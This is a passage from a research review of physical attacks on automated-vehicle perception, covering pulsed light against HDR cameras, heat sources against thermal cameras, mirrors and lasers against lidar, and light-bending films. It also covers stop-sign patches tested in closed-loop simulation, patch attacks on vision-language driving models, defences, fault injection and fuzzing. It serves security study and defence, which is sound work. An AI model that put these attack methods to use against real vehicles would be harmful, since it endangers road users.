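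The researchers also tested a second commercial camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo images with lidar. The weakness recurred across different products and methods, which suggests that stereo matching itself is the cause. Before this work, most attack research on stereo depth had used edited images and assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model, according to *DepthVanish* (2025).

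*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a real-world driving test at a controlled site, where researchers projected a visual pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Half a second of this manipulation was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular automated-driving program. The evidence for speeds up to 40 km/h comes from simulation.

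Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that such errors can also happen naturally, for instance in front of a striped fence. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) assumed no attacker. They collected almost 3,000 scenes containing visual illusions, such as flat artwork that appears three-dimensional, and found that these misled depth estimation from one camera, two cameras and several views.

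### High-dynamic-range cameras: inconsistent exposures

A camera cannot capture a dark street and bright headlights well in a single exposure. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). The short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and the long ones in shadows. The method relies on the lighting staying the same while the exposures are taken.

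Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke this assumption with pulsed light that reached some exposures more than others. Their attack needs a clear line of sight to the camera, but it doesn't require access to the camera or knowledge of how it merges the exposures. To check that brightness alone was not responsible, they compared the pulses with continuous light of matched brightness and with light flashing at random frequencies.

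The results differed greatly between cameras. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker under the attack than under continuous light. On a Wyze home surveillance camera, the figure was 33.7%. The Wyze camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten attack trials, as it would in poor visibility, but in none of the ten trials with continuous light or the ten with random flashing. Two other cameras mainly produced brighter images, and another lost contrast in parts of the picture.

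One of the cameras was not using HDR, yet 27.0% of its frames were at least 50% darker under the attack than under continuous light, so merged exposures do not explain all of the darkening. However, only 1.0% of this camera's frames were at least 80% darker, far fewer than on the iPhone or the Wyze camera. This supports Domeke and colleagues' explanation for the most extreme cases.

The effect weakened quickly outside favourable conditions. On the iPhone, the change in brightness fell by about four-fifths as the distance grew from two metres to eight, and by about three-quarters when the light pointed 30 degrees away from the camera. The effect almost disappeared in an ordinary lit room. A car at 40 km/h covers eight metres in about 0.7 seconds.

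Domeke and colleagues also tried the attack on a parked car fitted with a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance program openpilot. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23.0% of frames, while the areas around a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter. When an object stood ahead, openpilot's screen showed a red, blocked path without the attack and no path during it. The researchers do not attribute this to a particular part of the software, and because the car was parked, they could not test whether a moving one would have braked.

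### Thermal cameras: hidden and imaginary pedestrians

Thermal cameras form an image from the heat that people, animals and vehicles give off, so they work in darkness and fog. Developers including Zoox and Nuro have added them to their vehicles. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed heat sources in view of three thermal cameras and found three weaknesses.

A very hot object can reduce the contrast between other things in a thermal camera's image. The sensor distinguishes thousands of heat levels, but the finished image usually has only 256 shades. Suppose a pedestrian is 84 shades brighter than the street behind. If a very hot object enters the scene and the camera stretches its scale evenly to cover six times the range, the difference shrinks to 14 shades, and a detector may miss the pedestrian. Cameras normally use uneven scales to prevent this, but Bhupathiraju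 and colleagues found that the scale can become almost even when temperatures in the scene vary widely.

Thermal cameras are also vulnerable during calibration, when they correct their pixels. This happens every few minutes, and a heat source in view at the time can leave an after-image that lasts for minutes after the source is gone. The last weakness is reflection inside the lens, which can produce a ghost image elsewhere in the picture.

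The researchers tested the contrast and calibration weaknesses on a car driving at 40 km/h, with three object detectors:

| Thermal camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian detected |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | At least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | At least 91.8% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | At least 83.6% |

The 91% success rate for false obstacles in the study's abstract is for the most susceptible camera. The Boson was the most susceptible to missed pedestrians but the least susceptible to false ones, so a single rating for each camera would be misleading. In a separate night-time test, all three detectors found a crossing pedestrian at least 96% of the time without the heat source, but with it they missed the pedestrian every time on the Boson and the T2S. For that test, however, the researchers set the Boson's contrast processing to imitate a scene with widely varying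 temperatures, so the Boson result assumes such a scene.

Warm weather made the after-images harder to produce. On the Boson, the success rate fell from 90% at night to 73% by day, even with longer exposure to the heat. Ghost images appeared only when the heat source was very close to the camera, and they were much less effective when the camera was moving. On a small ground robot moving at 2.5 km/h, the three detectors reported a false pedestrian in 76%, 28% and 24% of cases.

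Adding an ordinary camera gave only partial protection. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two networks that combine thermal and visible images. After-images deceived the networks in at most 56.4% and 69.7% of cases, but ghost images deceived them in up to 98.0% and 91.1%, even though the visible images showed no pedestrian. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of such attacks, warns that a false heat image can determine the result if the software trusts thermal detections when the visible image is dark.

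These results complicate the case for redundant sensors, because adding a sensor does not remove the trade-off between missed pedestrians and needless stops. If a car with two sensors brakes whenever either one detects a pedestrian, an attacker has to deceive both to hide somebody, but only one to cause a needless stop. Requiring both sensors to agree makes needless stops harder to cause but pedestrians easier to hide.

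### Lidar: mirrors and false points

Lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, assuming that the pulse travelled in a straight line, which is false when a mirror redirects it. If a mirror five metres from the sensor reflects the pulse onto a van seven metres farther along the new path, the lidar will report an object 12 metres away in the direction of the mirror. A mirror can also deflect pulses away from a real obstacle, so that no echo returns.

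Yahia, Alla and colleagues examined both effects in *Seeing is Deceiving*, a paper summarised in the programme of a vehicle-security conference, USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). They used a vehicle running Autoware and traced the errors from the lidar to the brakes. Even small mirrors produced false detections that the software labelled as vehicles, and these could trigger emergency braking. Whether and where a false object appeared depended on the mirror's distance, angle and area.

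The mirror need not be part of an attack, since a mirrored shopfront could cause the same errors.

An attacker can use a laser to add false points to a lidar's measurements. A camera can expose crude versions of this attack because its image shows nothing where the false object should be. Gupta and Passerone describe a more careful version by Hallyburton and colleagues, which keeps the false points consistent with the camera image. Comparing the two sensors is not a useful check against this version. Hallyburton and colleagues tested it on three lidar-only designs and five models that combine lidar with a camera.

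### Perspective shifts: correct objects in the wrong place

The attacks described so far work from a distance. *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, which won the best-paper award at the same conference, describes an attack that requires contact with the car. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues placed a light-bending film in front of cameras and lidars. The sensor then covers a different part of the scene from the one the software expects.

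The tests began in a digital simulation, continued in the laboratory and then moved to an automated research vehicle. Shifts of 20 degrees significantly disrupted the camera's lane detection and the lidar's estimate of the car's own movement. Such errors could lead a car into the opposite lane. The object detectors' confidence scores hardly changed, even though the objects now appeared in the wrong positions.

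If the software misjudges the direction of an object 20 metres away by 20 degrees, it places the object about 20 × sin 20°, or seven metres, too far to one side. This is roughly the width of two traffic lanes. A monitor that checks only for low confidence would miss the error, because the detector has correctly recognised the object. Calipari and colleagues instead propose looking for optical traces of the film and for inconsistencies in the scene.

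Because the attack requires contact, it is less feasible than one from the roadside, at least against a supervised car. It may be more feasible against a driverless taxi parked overnight on a street, so a threat analysis would have to rate these situations separately.

### Radar and satellite positioning

Radar works in fog and darkness, but that does not protect it from attackers. It determines distance and speed from radio echoes, so a false signal that resembles an echo can in principle add an object or change its apparent position. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' thermal study cites work by Hunt and colleagues that exposed weaknesses in how radar systems process signals.

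A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals. The signals travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a ten-nanosecond timing error changes the measured distance to a satellite by about three metres, close to the width of a traffic lane. Small errors may be more dangerous than large ones, because software can easily reject a sudden jump of a kilometre.

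In *SLEIGHT*, also presented at VehicleSec, Asif and colleagues altered a drone's sensor data while keeping the changes physically plausible. They tested four intrusion-detection systems, both in software alone and with a real flight controller connected to a simulated flight. When they altered only the satellite-positioning data, the systems raised no alarm in more than 96% of cases. In the single-drone experiments, the landing point shifted by up to about 11 metres.

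These figures do not transfer directly to cars. The attacker in *SLEIGHT* already had access to the drone's data and did not have to transmit a false satellite signal. A driverless car can also compare its satellite position with lidar measurements and a stored map. Still, the experiment shows that a plausibility check can miss an error whose growth stays within the range of normal movement.

### From a wrong output to a crash

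Laboratory tests are good for showing that a weakness exists and what causes it, because researchers can change one condition at a time. The comparison with continuous light helped Domeke and colleagues separate the effect of the light's timing from that of its brightness. In the thermal study, a contrast method that ignored the hot region restored detection to at least 96%, which is further evidence that contrast was the cause.

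It is harder to show that a wrong output would cause a crash. The traffic cone became much darker in 23 of 100 frames, but those frames could have been consecutive or scattered among good ones, so the percentage is not enough to determine whether a moving car would hit the cone.

Nor does a success rate show how likely an attack is. The probability that an attack on perception causes a crash in a given period is approximately

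P(attempt) × P(suitable conditions) × P(wrong output) × P(crash),

where each probability assumes that the earlier events have occurred. Laboratory tests mainly estimate the third term, and often only for conditions that the researchers chose because they favoured the attack. A success rate of 91% is therefore compatible with a very low risk if hardly anybody tries, and with a high one if attempts become common. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, noted in a VehicleSec keynote that researchers had demonstrated remote takeovers of ordinary cars, but that there was little evidence of similar attacks outside research. His observation concerns car hacking in general, and past restraint is weak evidence about future attackers.

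A SOTIF team can use the same tests without estimating how often someone will attempt an attack. It only needs to know how often a car passes striped fences, hot exhaust pipes or mirrored shopfronts, and how often each one causes a dangerous error.

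## Simulated driving with an attacker present

A laboratory test can show that a detector misses an altered stop sign, but not whether the car then drives past it. To test this safely, researchers connect a driving program to a simulator, place the attack in the simulated scene and let the program drive. This test is closed-loop because the car's actions change its next camera image.

### How a car can stop at a sign its detector missed

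Suppose that a taxi approaches a stop sign at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, and brakes at a moderate 3.4 m/s². Its braking distance is

v² / 2a = 11.1² / (2 × 3.4) ≈ 18 metres.

If the detector misses the sign from 60 to 40 metres away but finds it at 30, the taxi still stops in time. A stored map or another sensor may also supply what the camera missed.

Once the detector has found the sign or any other object, tracking software stores the object's position and speed, predicts where it should appear in the next image, and looks for a detection that overlaps with the prediction. If the tracker finds one, it corrects its estimate. If not, it uses the prediction for a while. One setting determines how many detections the tracker needs before it accepts a new object, and another determines how many frames may pass without a detection before it deletes an old one. *Fooling Detection Alone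 is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended values of 0.2 seconds and two seconds, which are six frames and 60 frames for a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

An attack that only hides the sign from the detector must succeed in 60 consecutive frames to make the tracker drop the sign. One detection in every 60 frames is enough to keep the sign tracked, so even a success rate of 59/60, or about 98%, can have no effect on tracking. The highest success rate that Jia and colleagues knew of from a road test was about 70%.

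The 98% figure was calculated from the tracker's settings, not measured in an experiment. Whether an attack works depends on the longest unbroken run of misses, which can't be determined from a percentage. If every frame were an independent trial, an attack that succeeded in 90% of frames would have about a one in 560 chance (0.9⁶⁰) of hiding the sign throughout a given stretch of 60 frames. But consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so misses tend to cluster. An attack that succeeded in only 70 of 100 frames could still erase the sign if 60 of those misses were consecutive.

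A tracker's memory can also preserve an error. Jia and colleagues devised an attack in which a few falsified detections made the tracker assign a vehicle a false direction of movement. A parked car could then seem to pull out in front, and the tracker could keep this false movement for up to two seconds, during which a taxi at 40 km/h covers 22 metres. The attack could also make a car ahead seem to leave the lane. The tracker could then take 0.2 seconds to start tracking it again, in which time the taxi covers about two metres.

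On 20 video clips, this attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, while an attack on detection alone succeeded at most 25% of the time. However, the researchers chose the clips by hand from a random sample of 100. They also altered recorded video, so no car reacted to the false tracks.

### PASS: three stop-sign attacks on a complete driving program

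Few researchers were testing whole driving systems in early 2022. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, 16 of 63 entries (25.4%) included system-level tests. A paper could have more than one entry if it attacked several components or also proposed a defence. In a similar survey of drone security, every attack study had tested the whole system. Cost is one reason for the difference. Shen and colleagues cite a price of $250,000 for a single automated test vehicle.

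The survey also found far more attacks than defences, 54 entries against nine. Drone security was almost evenly divided.

Shen and colleagues built a shared simulation platform, PASS, to make system-level tests cheaper. They used it to test three published attacks that alter a stop sign's surface to hide it from a detector: ShapeShifter, Robust Physical Perturbations and Seeing Isn't Believing. The simulated car approached the sign in all 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph (16 to 48 km/h), three times of day and three kinds of weather.

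The driving program processed 20 frames a second. Its tracker accepted a sign after four detections and deleted it after 40 consecutive misses, so it again kept an undetected sign for two seconds. One version of the program estimated the distance to the sign from a stored map, and another from the sign's apparent size. A third version combined the camera's detections with stop signs recorded on the map.

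| Attack | Highest share of misses in any 50 consecutive frames | Stop-line violations |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | 97–100% | In every run at 10 mph, in two of the three versions; none at 15–30 mph |
| Robust Physical Perturbations | 50–100%, depending on speed and conditions | None |
| Seeing Isn't Believing | 47–100%, depending on speed | None |

Shen and colleagues attribute the low number of violations mainly to the tracker. The attacks worked well close to the sign, but by then the detector had already found the sign and the tracker still had it in memory, so the car still stopped. The detector sometimes missed the sign for more than 40 frames in a row, which is longer than the tracker's memory, but the published figures do not show where on the approach this happened.

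Speed matters because the tracker's memory of a sign lasts for a fixed time, so a faster car travels farther before it expires. In two seconds a car covers nine metres at 10 mph and 27 metres at 30 mph. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within ten metres, but in only about 70% within 30 metres. At 10 mph, the tracker's memory expired while the car was still within the range where the attack worked reliably, so the car drove on without stopping. The version with mapped stop signs still stopped at 10 mph because the attack had not altered the map.

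The evidence is weaker for one of the three attacks, Seeing Isn't Believing, because Shen and colleagues could not reproduce it. Instead, they deleted detections at random, at the miss rates its inventors had published for each distance and angle. Light and weather could not affect these deletions. Random deletion also breaks up long runs of misses. If the simulator deletes each detection with a probability of 60%, the chance of 40 misses in a row is 0.6⁴⁰, about one in 750 million. On a real road, each frame closely resembles the one before, so the same 60% miss rate could come from a single long run of misses.

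### An attack designed for the whole system

For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs from the driving lane at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often four detectors recognised them. They then reproduced these rates in a simulator by deleting detections at random. They tested five pairings of attack and detector, with ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and none caused a violation.

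On the detectors alone, the same pairings had success rates of 5.2% to 71.2%. The highest figure overstates the attack's effect because it is an average over nine distance bands, and beyond 20 metres the detector in that pairing did not recognise the unaltered sign either. The miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged in the same way, was 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

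Wang and colleagues then designed an attack around the complete system, including the tracker and the car's braking. The violation rate rose by around 70%, presumably in percentage points, since the earlier attacks had caused no violations. The tracker had therefore protected the car mainly against attacks that didn't account for it. A research tracker may also not be a good model of the sign memory in cars on sale.

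### How well the simulator matched the road

Closed-loop results depend on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones. Shen and colleagues checked this by driving 20 times towards a printed ShapeShifter sign on a closed road at 10 mph, with a phone on the windscreen as the camera. They compared the detector's confidence during each drive with its confidence during one simulated drive. The correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.75. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two confidence curves matched after shifting and scaling, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

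A correlation of 0.75 between the simulated and real drives is reasonable evidence that the simulator reproduced the general course of the attack. But the simulated drive accounts for only about 56% (0.75²) of the variation in a typical real one. Both drives also approach the same kind of sign, and any shared trend with distance raises the correlation even if the finer details differ.

A constant difference between the curves also doesn't affect their correlation, but it can determine whether the car detects the sign. In PASS, this detector reported a sign when its confidence exceeded 0.3. Suppose its confidence varied between 0.35 and 0.55 in the simulator and was always 0.2 lower on the road. The correlation would be perfect, but the simulated car would detect the sign in every frame and the real car would miss it in most of them.

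The comparison also covered only one attack at one low speed, and it checked only the detector's output, not whether a real car would brake as the simulated one did. Shen and colleagues still judged the simulator faithful enough to test this kind of attack. It seems faithful enough to show that a high miss rate need not cause a violation, but not to predict the exact speed at which violations begin.

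### Do end-to-end models lose the tracker's protection?

Many end-to-end models have no separate tracker. If the tracker is why some attacks failed in PASS, those attacks might succeed against these models. Several closed-loop studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to this question, all using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested NEAT, TCP and Rails, three driving programs from a public competition. They placed printed-style patches in the simulated scene, some intended to make the car stop and others to make it steer wrongly. They assumed the attacker knew the neural network completely but not the rest of the program.

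The stopping attack kept the cars from completing their routes with all three programs. The researchers tried the steering attacks on NEAT and TCP. Both networks predict a series of points for the car to drive through, and the patches shifted these points, but the cars stayed on course. Each program has a rule that compares the predicted direction with the planned route, using satellite positioning, and follows the route if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the car left its lane. NEAT kept to its turn even without the rule, probably because of its controller, which converts the predicted points into steering commands.

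A wrong turn is easier to detect than an unjustified stop, because the planned route specifies where the car should go, whereas a car may have good reason to stop almost anywhere. Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. This protection depends on a correct satellite position, which they assumed the attacker could not falsify.

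The simulated stopping attack also had an advantage over a real one. Simulated daylight bleached the patch's colours, so the researchers switched off lighting effects on the patch. A printed patch on a real road would have to work in changing light.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, studied attacks that affect only some of the frames. They tested two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. The simulated attacks blurred the camera images, distorted them with coloured stripes like those caused by electromagnetic interference, or changed them digitally to suggest objects that were not there. The other sensors, including lidar, worked normally.

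The researchers measured a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

| Blurred frames | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
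| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The simulation ran at 20 frames a second, so blurring every 11th frame disturbed the camera about twice a second. Transfuser had two collisions under these conditions. A tracker with a two-second memory is designed to bridge single-frame gaps, so the collisions suggest that Transfuser has no equally effective way to do this.

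But the results vary too much to be conclusive. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 0.3 when every frame was distorted, 100 when every fourth was, and 21.6 when only every 11th was. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the nine interference settings, higher than its score without any attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion covers something important. They also acknowledge some randomness in the simulation. With one route and one score for each setting, a chance encounter in traffic could decide the outcome.

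Very different behaviour can also produce similar scores. Transfuser scored close to zero under both continuous blur and the strongest continuous interference. With blur, it had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. With interference, it got stuck after about three metres without a recorded infraction.

Under attack, Interfuser usually lost less of its score than Transfuser. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to Interfuser's safety controller, which limits the final driving commands. However, even without an attack, Interfuser's caution made it drive so slowly and stop so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

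Vision-language models may fail for longer at a time. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models by placing patches on advertising panels in two simulated scenes. In one scene a pedestrian was crossing the road, and in the other a concrete barrier ran along a motorway. The models recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch.

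These frames were half a second apart, and the unsafe recommendations lasted on average for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, or three to four seconds. That is longer than the two-second memory in PASS. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring several frames to agree would not have helped, but they inferred this from how long the recommendations lasted and did not test such a defence. The durations are also approximate, because at the stated speeds and distances each approach has room for seven or eight samples, whereas the study reports eight to 12.

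Fernandez and colleagues describe their experiments as closed-loop, but they counted recommendations, not collisions. A later check might have overruled an unsafe recommendation, as the route rule did in TCP. Recognising the danger did not always lead to a safe recommendation. In the pedestrian scene, the model LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames and recommended driving on in 68.4%. These shares total 116.6%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of those frames.

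Much of the other work on these models tests only at component level. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) altered recorded driving videos and changed the steering angle predicted by three end-to-end models by 3.5 to 29 degrees on average. Because the test used recordings, it could not show whether a car would have recovered in the next frame. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly evaluates a model's answers to simulated images. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) uses a closed loop, but the difficulty comes from other vehicles that cut in or brake suddenly, not from deceived sensors.

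End-to-end models therefore seem to lose some of the tracker's protection, particularly against brief disturbances, but they can have other safeguards. None of these studies ran the same model with and without a tracker, which would be the most direct test. The most effective safeguards relied on information the attack had not altered, such as the mapped stop signs in PASS and the planned route in TCP. A tracker is weaker in this respect because it stores only the same detector's earlier output.

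### Why defences need an attacker who knows about them

Of the nine defences in Shen and colleagues' survey, six look for inconsistencies, for example between a lidar and a stereo camera, or between a detected object and its surroundings. The other three try to make the software harder to mislead. In the three papers that reported tests against an adaptive attacker, one team applied existing attacks to its defence, another attacked the camera and the lidar at the same time, and a third designed new attacks against the assumptions behind its own two defences but failed to break them.

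Testing a car's defence against a list of published attacks measures the highest success rate among those attacks. A real attacker can choose any feasible attack, including one devised after studying the defence, so the highest success rate available to that attacker is at least as high and may be much higher. Even if the defence stops every attack on the list, the test does not establish an upper limit on the risk.

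PASS in effect tested the tracker as a defence against attacks designed for detectors, and the tracker did well. It did much worse against attacks that Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues designed with the tracker in mind. TCP's route rule has not had a comparable test, because the attacker in that study did not know the rule existed. Wong and colleagues recommend that future threat models include attackers who know about the defence.

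Sahu and colleagues' own defence has the same gap. They trained a small neural network to compare images from three cameras across two consecutive moments and classify them as normal or as one of the study's three attacks. It made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a different route. But training and testing used the same three attacks, so the perfect score is little evidence that the network would detect a fourth kind. When the researchers looked for unusual images without training the software on the attacks, blurred images stood out to some extent, but images from the other two attacks were hard to distinguish from normal ones.

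Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers knew nothing about the detector. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise makes difficult. This is plausible for the blur and the interference, but it does not apply to the digital attack, which changes the image data directly.

Curran and colleagues describe the field as a game of cat and mouse, in which a new attack soon gets around each new defence. They note that researchers often evaluate defences as an afterthought and can seldom prove them secure. One solution would be certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter a model's output. Shen and colleagues report that, when they wrote, such guarantees covered only small digital changes to images. Extending them to altered objects and sensor interference was an unsolved problem,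 and the methods were probably too slow for a moving car.

A defence must also avoid false alarms when nobody is attacking. Sahu and colleagues' detector raised none on 1,780 normal samples. By the statistical rule used earlier for stop signs, this shows with 95% confidence only that the true false-alarm rate is below about one in 590. At 20 checks a second, a rate just below that limit would still mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds. Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could respond to an alarm by parking safely, but leave this to future work. Frequent false alarms would make that response impractical and could cause the same needless stops that some attackers want.

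## Fault injection and automated scenario search

Safety engineers also look for conditions that make driving software fail, usually without assuming an attacker. In fault injection, they insert an error into the system and watch how the car responds. In scenario search, a program varies the traffic, the weather and the route until the car does something dangerous. Both methods can closely resemble an attack, and researchers have adapted both for security testing.

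### How fault injection works

*Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), a survey, describes fault injection as stressing a system in an unusual way to see how it reacts. For hardware this may mean an abnormal temperature or voltage, and for software an abnormal input. A simulated test of the taxi could go as follows:

1. Engineers run the drive without a fault and record the taxi's commands, its path and its distance from other road users. They call this the golden run.
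2. They choose a fault, such as a pedestrian vanishing from the list of detected objects.
3. They choose a place to insert it. They could flip a bit in the processor, or overwrite the list as it leaves the perception software.
4. They choose a moment and a duration, for instance one camera frame as the taxi nears a crossing.
5. They repeat the drive with the fault and compare it with the golden run.

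The comparison shows how far the error spread. It may have died out inside the software or changed a braking command. A wrong command doesn't necessarily endanger anyone, because the software may correct it when it processes the next camera frame.

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues tested two driving programs in simulation, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's open-source Apollo 3.0. They ran each scenario 50 times without faults (golden runs), which showed how much the drives normally varied. They counted a run as hazardous if the car left its lane or came within one metre of an obstacle in its path.

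Jha and colleagues flipped bits in the graphics processor in 2,400 runs with DriveAV. Only 1.9% of these faults changed a driving command, and none caused a hazard. Another 7.35% made the software crash or hang. The researchers expected a backup system to handle those cases but did not test one.

Longer faults were more dangerous if they came at a bad time. DriveAV recovered from 30 consecutive frames of a false throttle command by braking harder afterwards. A fault of the same length made Apollo unsafe in one run because it began when the car had too little time left to stop.

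### Choosing faults with machine learning

Most randomly injected faults occur at moments when they do no harm, but testing every possible fault takes too long. Jha and colleagues could inject 41 types of single fault at any of the 2,400 frames in each Apollo scenario, which gives 98,400 possible faults. At nine minutes a run, simulating all of them for one scenario would have taken 615 days.

They therefore used a model to predict which faults were worth simulating. It relied on a safety margin,

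δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A taxi that needs 18 metres to stop and has 25 metres of clear road has a margin of seven metres. The researchers looked for faults that would turn a positive margin into a zero or negative one.

The model was a Bayesian network, which uses linked probabilities to represent how variables influence one another. Jha and colleagues trained it on drives with and without random faults. For each frame of a golden run, it estimated how a given fault would change the car's speed and direction, and the researchers calculated the new margin from that estimate. The effect of a fault depends on when it occurs. In one example, another car changed lanes in front of the simulated car and cut its margin from 20 metres to two, and a false throttle command at that point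 caused a crash.

The search covered three Apollo scenarios and selected 561 faults in under four hours. In simulation, 460 of them (82%) caused hazards. The selected faults clustered in 68 of the 7,200 frames. One scenario contributed no faults because all the other vehicles stayed in another lane.

Jha and colleagues report that the search was 3,690 times as fast as trying every fault, but this compares the 615 days for trying every fault with only the four hours spent selecting faults. Simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours, which reduces the speed-up to a still large factor of about 250. The simulations covered only the faults that the model selected, so they do not show how many dangerous faults it missed.

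The comparison with random testing is less convincing. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. Yet the 460 confirmed faults are 0.16% of the 295,200 possible faults in the three scenarios, so 5,000 random draws from the same pool should have produced about eight hazards. The random tests evidently used a different mix of faults. They included the bit flips in DriveAV, whereas the guided search ran only on Apollo.

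### Random moments and chosen moments

A year later, in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) replaced random faults with a malicious program that falsified the apparent movement of other road users in simulated drives. They compared its results with those of the same manipulations made at random times, and with those of a baseline that also chose the target and the kind of manipulation at random.

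| Choice of moment | Runs with emergency braking | Runs with a "crash" |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the malicious program | 640 of 851 (75.2%) | 299 of 568 (52.6%) |
| Random, with the same manipulations | 230 of 851 (27.0%) | 29 of 568 (5.1%) |
| Random, with random targets and manipulations | 3 of 131 (2.3%) | 0 of 131 |

Attacks at the chosen moments caused about ten times as many crashes as attacks at random moments. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the random attacks also had random durations. The fully random baseline used a different driving scenario, so it is a weaker comparison.

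Some of these crashes might have been near misses on a road. The simulator halted when the car came within four metres of an object, so the researchers counted any run in which the safety margin fell below four metres as a crash, even though a car with a margin of three metres can still stop in time.

Even so, the result is relevant to the 2019 study, in which fewer than 1% of frames contained a critical fault, because an attacker who can recognise those frames can wait for one.

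### How a program searches for dangerous drives

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs to find bugs. For driving software, the input can be a whole drive. In *DriveFuzz*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) used this approach on Autoware and on Behavior Agent, a driving program that comes with the CARLA simulator.

The search program DriveFuzz began with 40 simple missions, each consisting of a map, a starting point and a destination. It added a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery patch to a mission, then created several variants by changing the weather or details of the new item, such as a pedestrian's path. It simulated each variant and checked for collisions, traffic violations and unexplained stops of more than 60 seconds.

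If nothing goes wrong, DriveFuzz scores the quality of the driving:

score = −(A + B + T + O + U + c/m).

A, B and T are the numbers of frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turning. O and U are the numbers of frames in which the car turned more or less sharply, respectively, than its steering should have made it turn. The closest distance to another road user is m, and c is an adjustable weight. With c = 1 and distances in metres, a drive with four frames of hard braking and a closest distance of half a metre scores −(4 + 2) = −6. A smooth drive with a closest distance of two metres scores −0.5.

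DriveFuzz keeps the scenario variant with the lowest driving score, adds another road user or slippery patch, and repeats. The search therefore moves towards worse driving even before an accident happens. DriveFuzz works without access to the source code because it changes only the simulated surroundings and measures only the car's movement.

Kim and colleagues traced the failures to 34 bugs, of which the developers had confirmed ten by the time of publication:

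| Software | Bugs found | Previously unknown | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 18 | 17 | 8 |
| Behavior Agent | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| CARLA simulator | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The unconfirmed bugs were still awaiting a response, so the low number does not mean that developers had rejected them.

Some of the bugs would be hard to find by testing one component alone. In Autoware, both perception and planning treated the car as a point, so its bumper could hit an obstacle that the planner had calculated it would clear. At the bottom of a steep hill, Autoware's lidar registered the flat road ahead as an obstacle, and the car stopped permanently. Behavior Agent treated stop signs as red lights and waited at them for a green light.

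In one of the three simulator bugs, Autoware kept sending correct steering commands, but CARLA failed to apply them, and the car hit a building. An automated search reports such a crash like any other, so somebody has to trace the cause before blaming the driving software.

A search also finds only the kinds of failure it was designed to find. AV-Fuzzer, an earlier program, varied the speed and manoeuvres of two nearby vehicles and looked for collisions between vehicles. Kim and colleagues concluded from its design and source code that it would miss 26 of their 34 bugs, but they did not run it on the same missions.

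### Newer searches

Several newer methods start from near misses. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) forecast where a simulated car could be in the next moments, identify near misses from those forecasts, and search for failures in similar scenarios. They tested modular and end-to-end driving systems in CARLA. Their method exposed 128.7% more failures than a random approach and was 2.49 times as fast. It also exposed 38.09% more failures than an existing failure predictor. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) describes a related search on Apollo that looks first for traffic conflicts and then for collisions.

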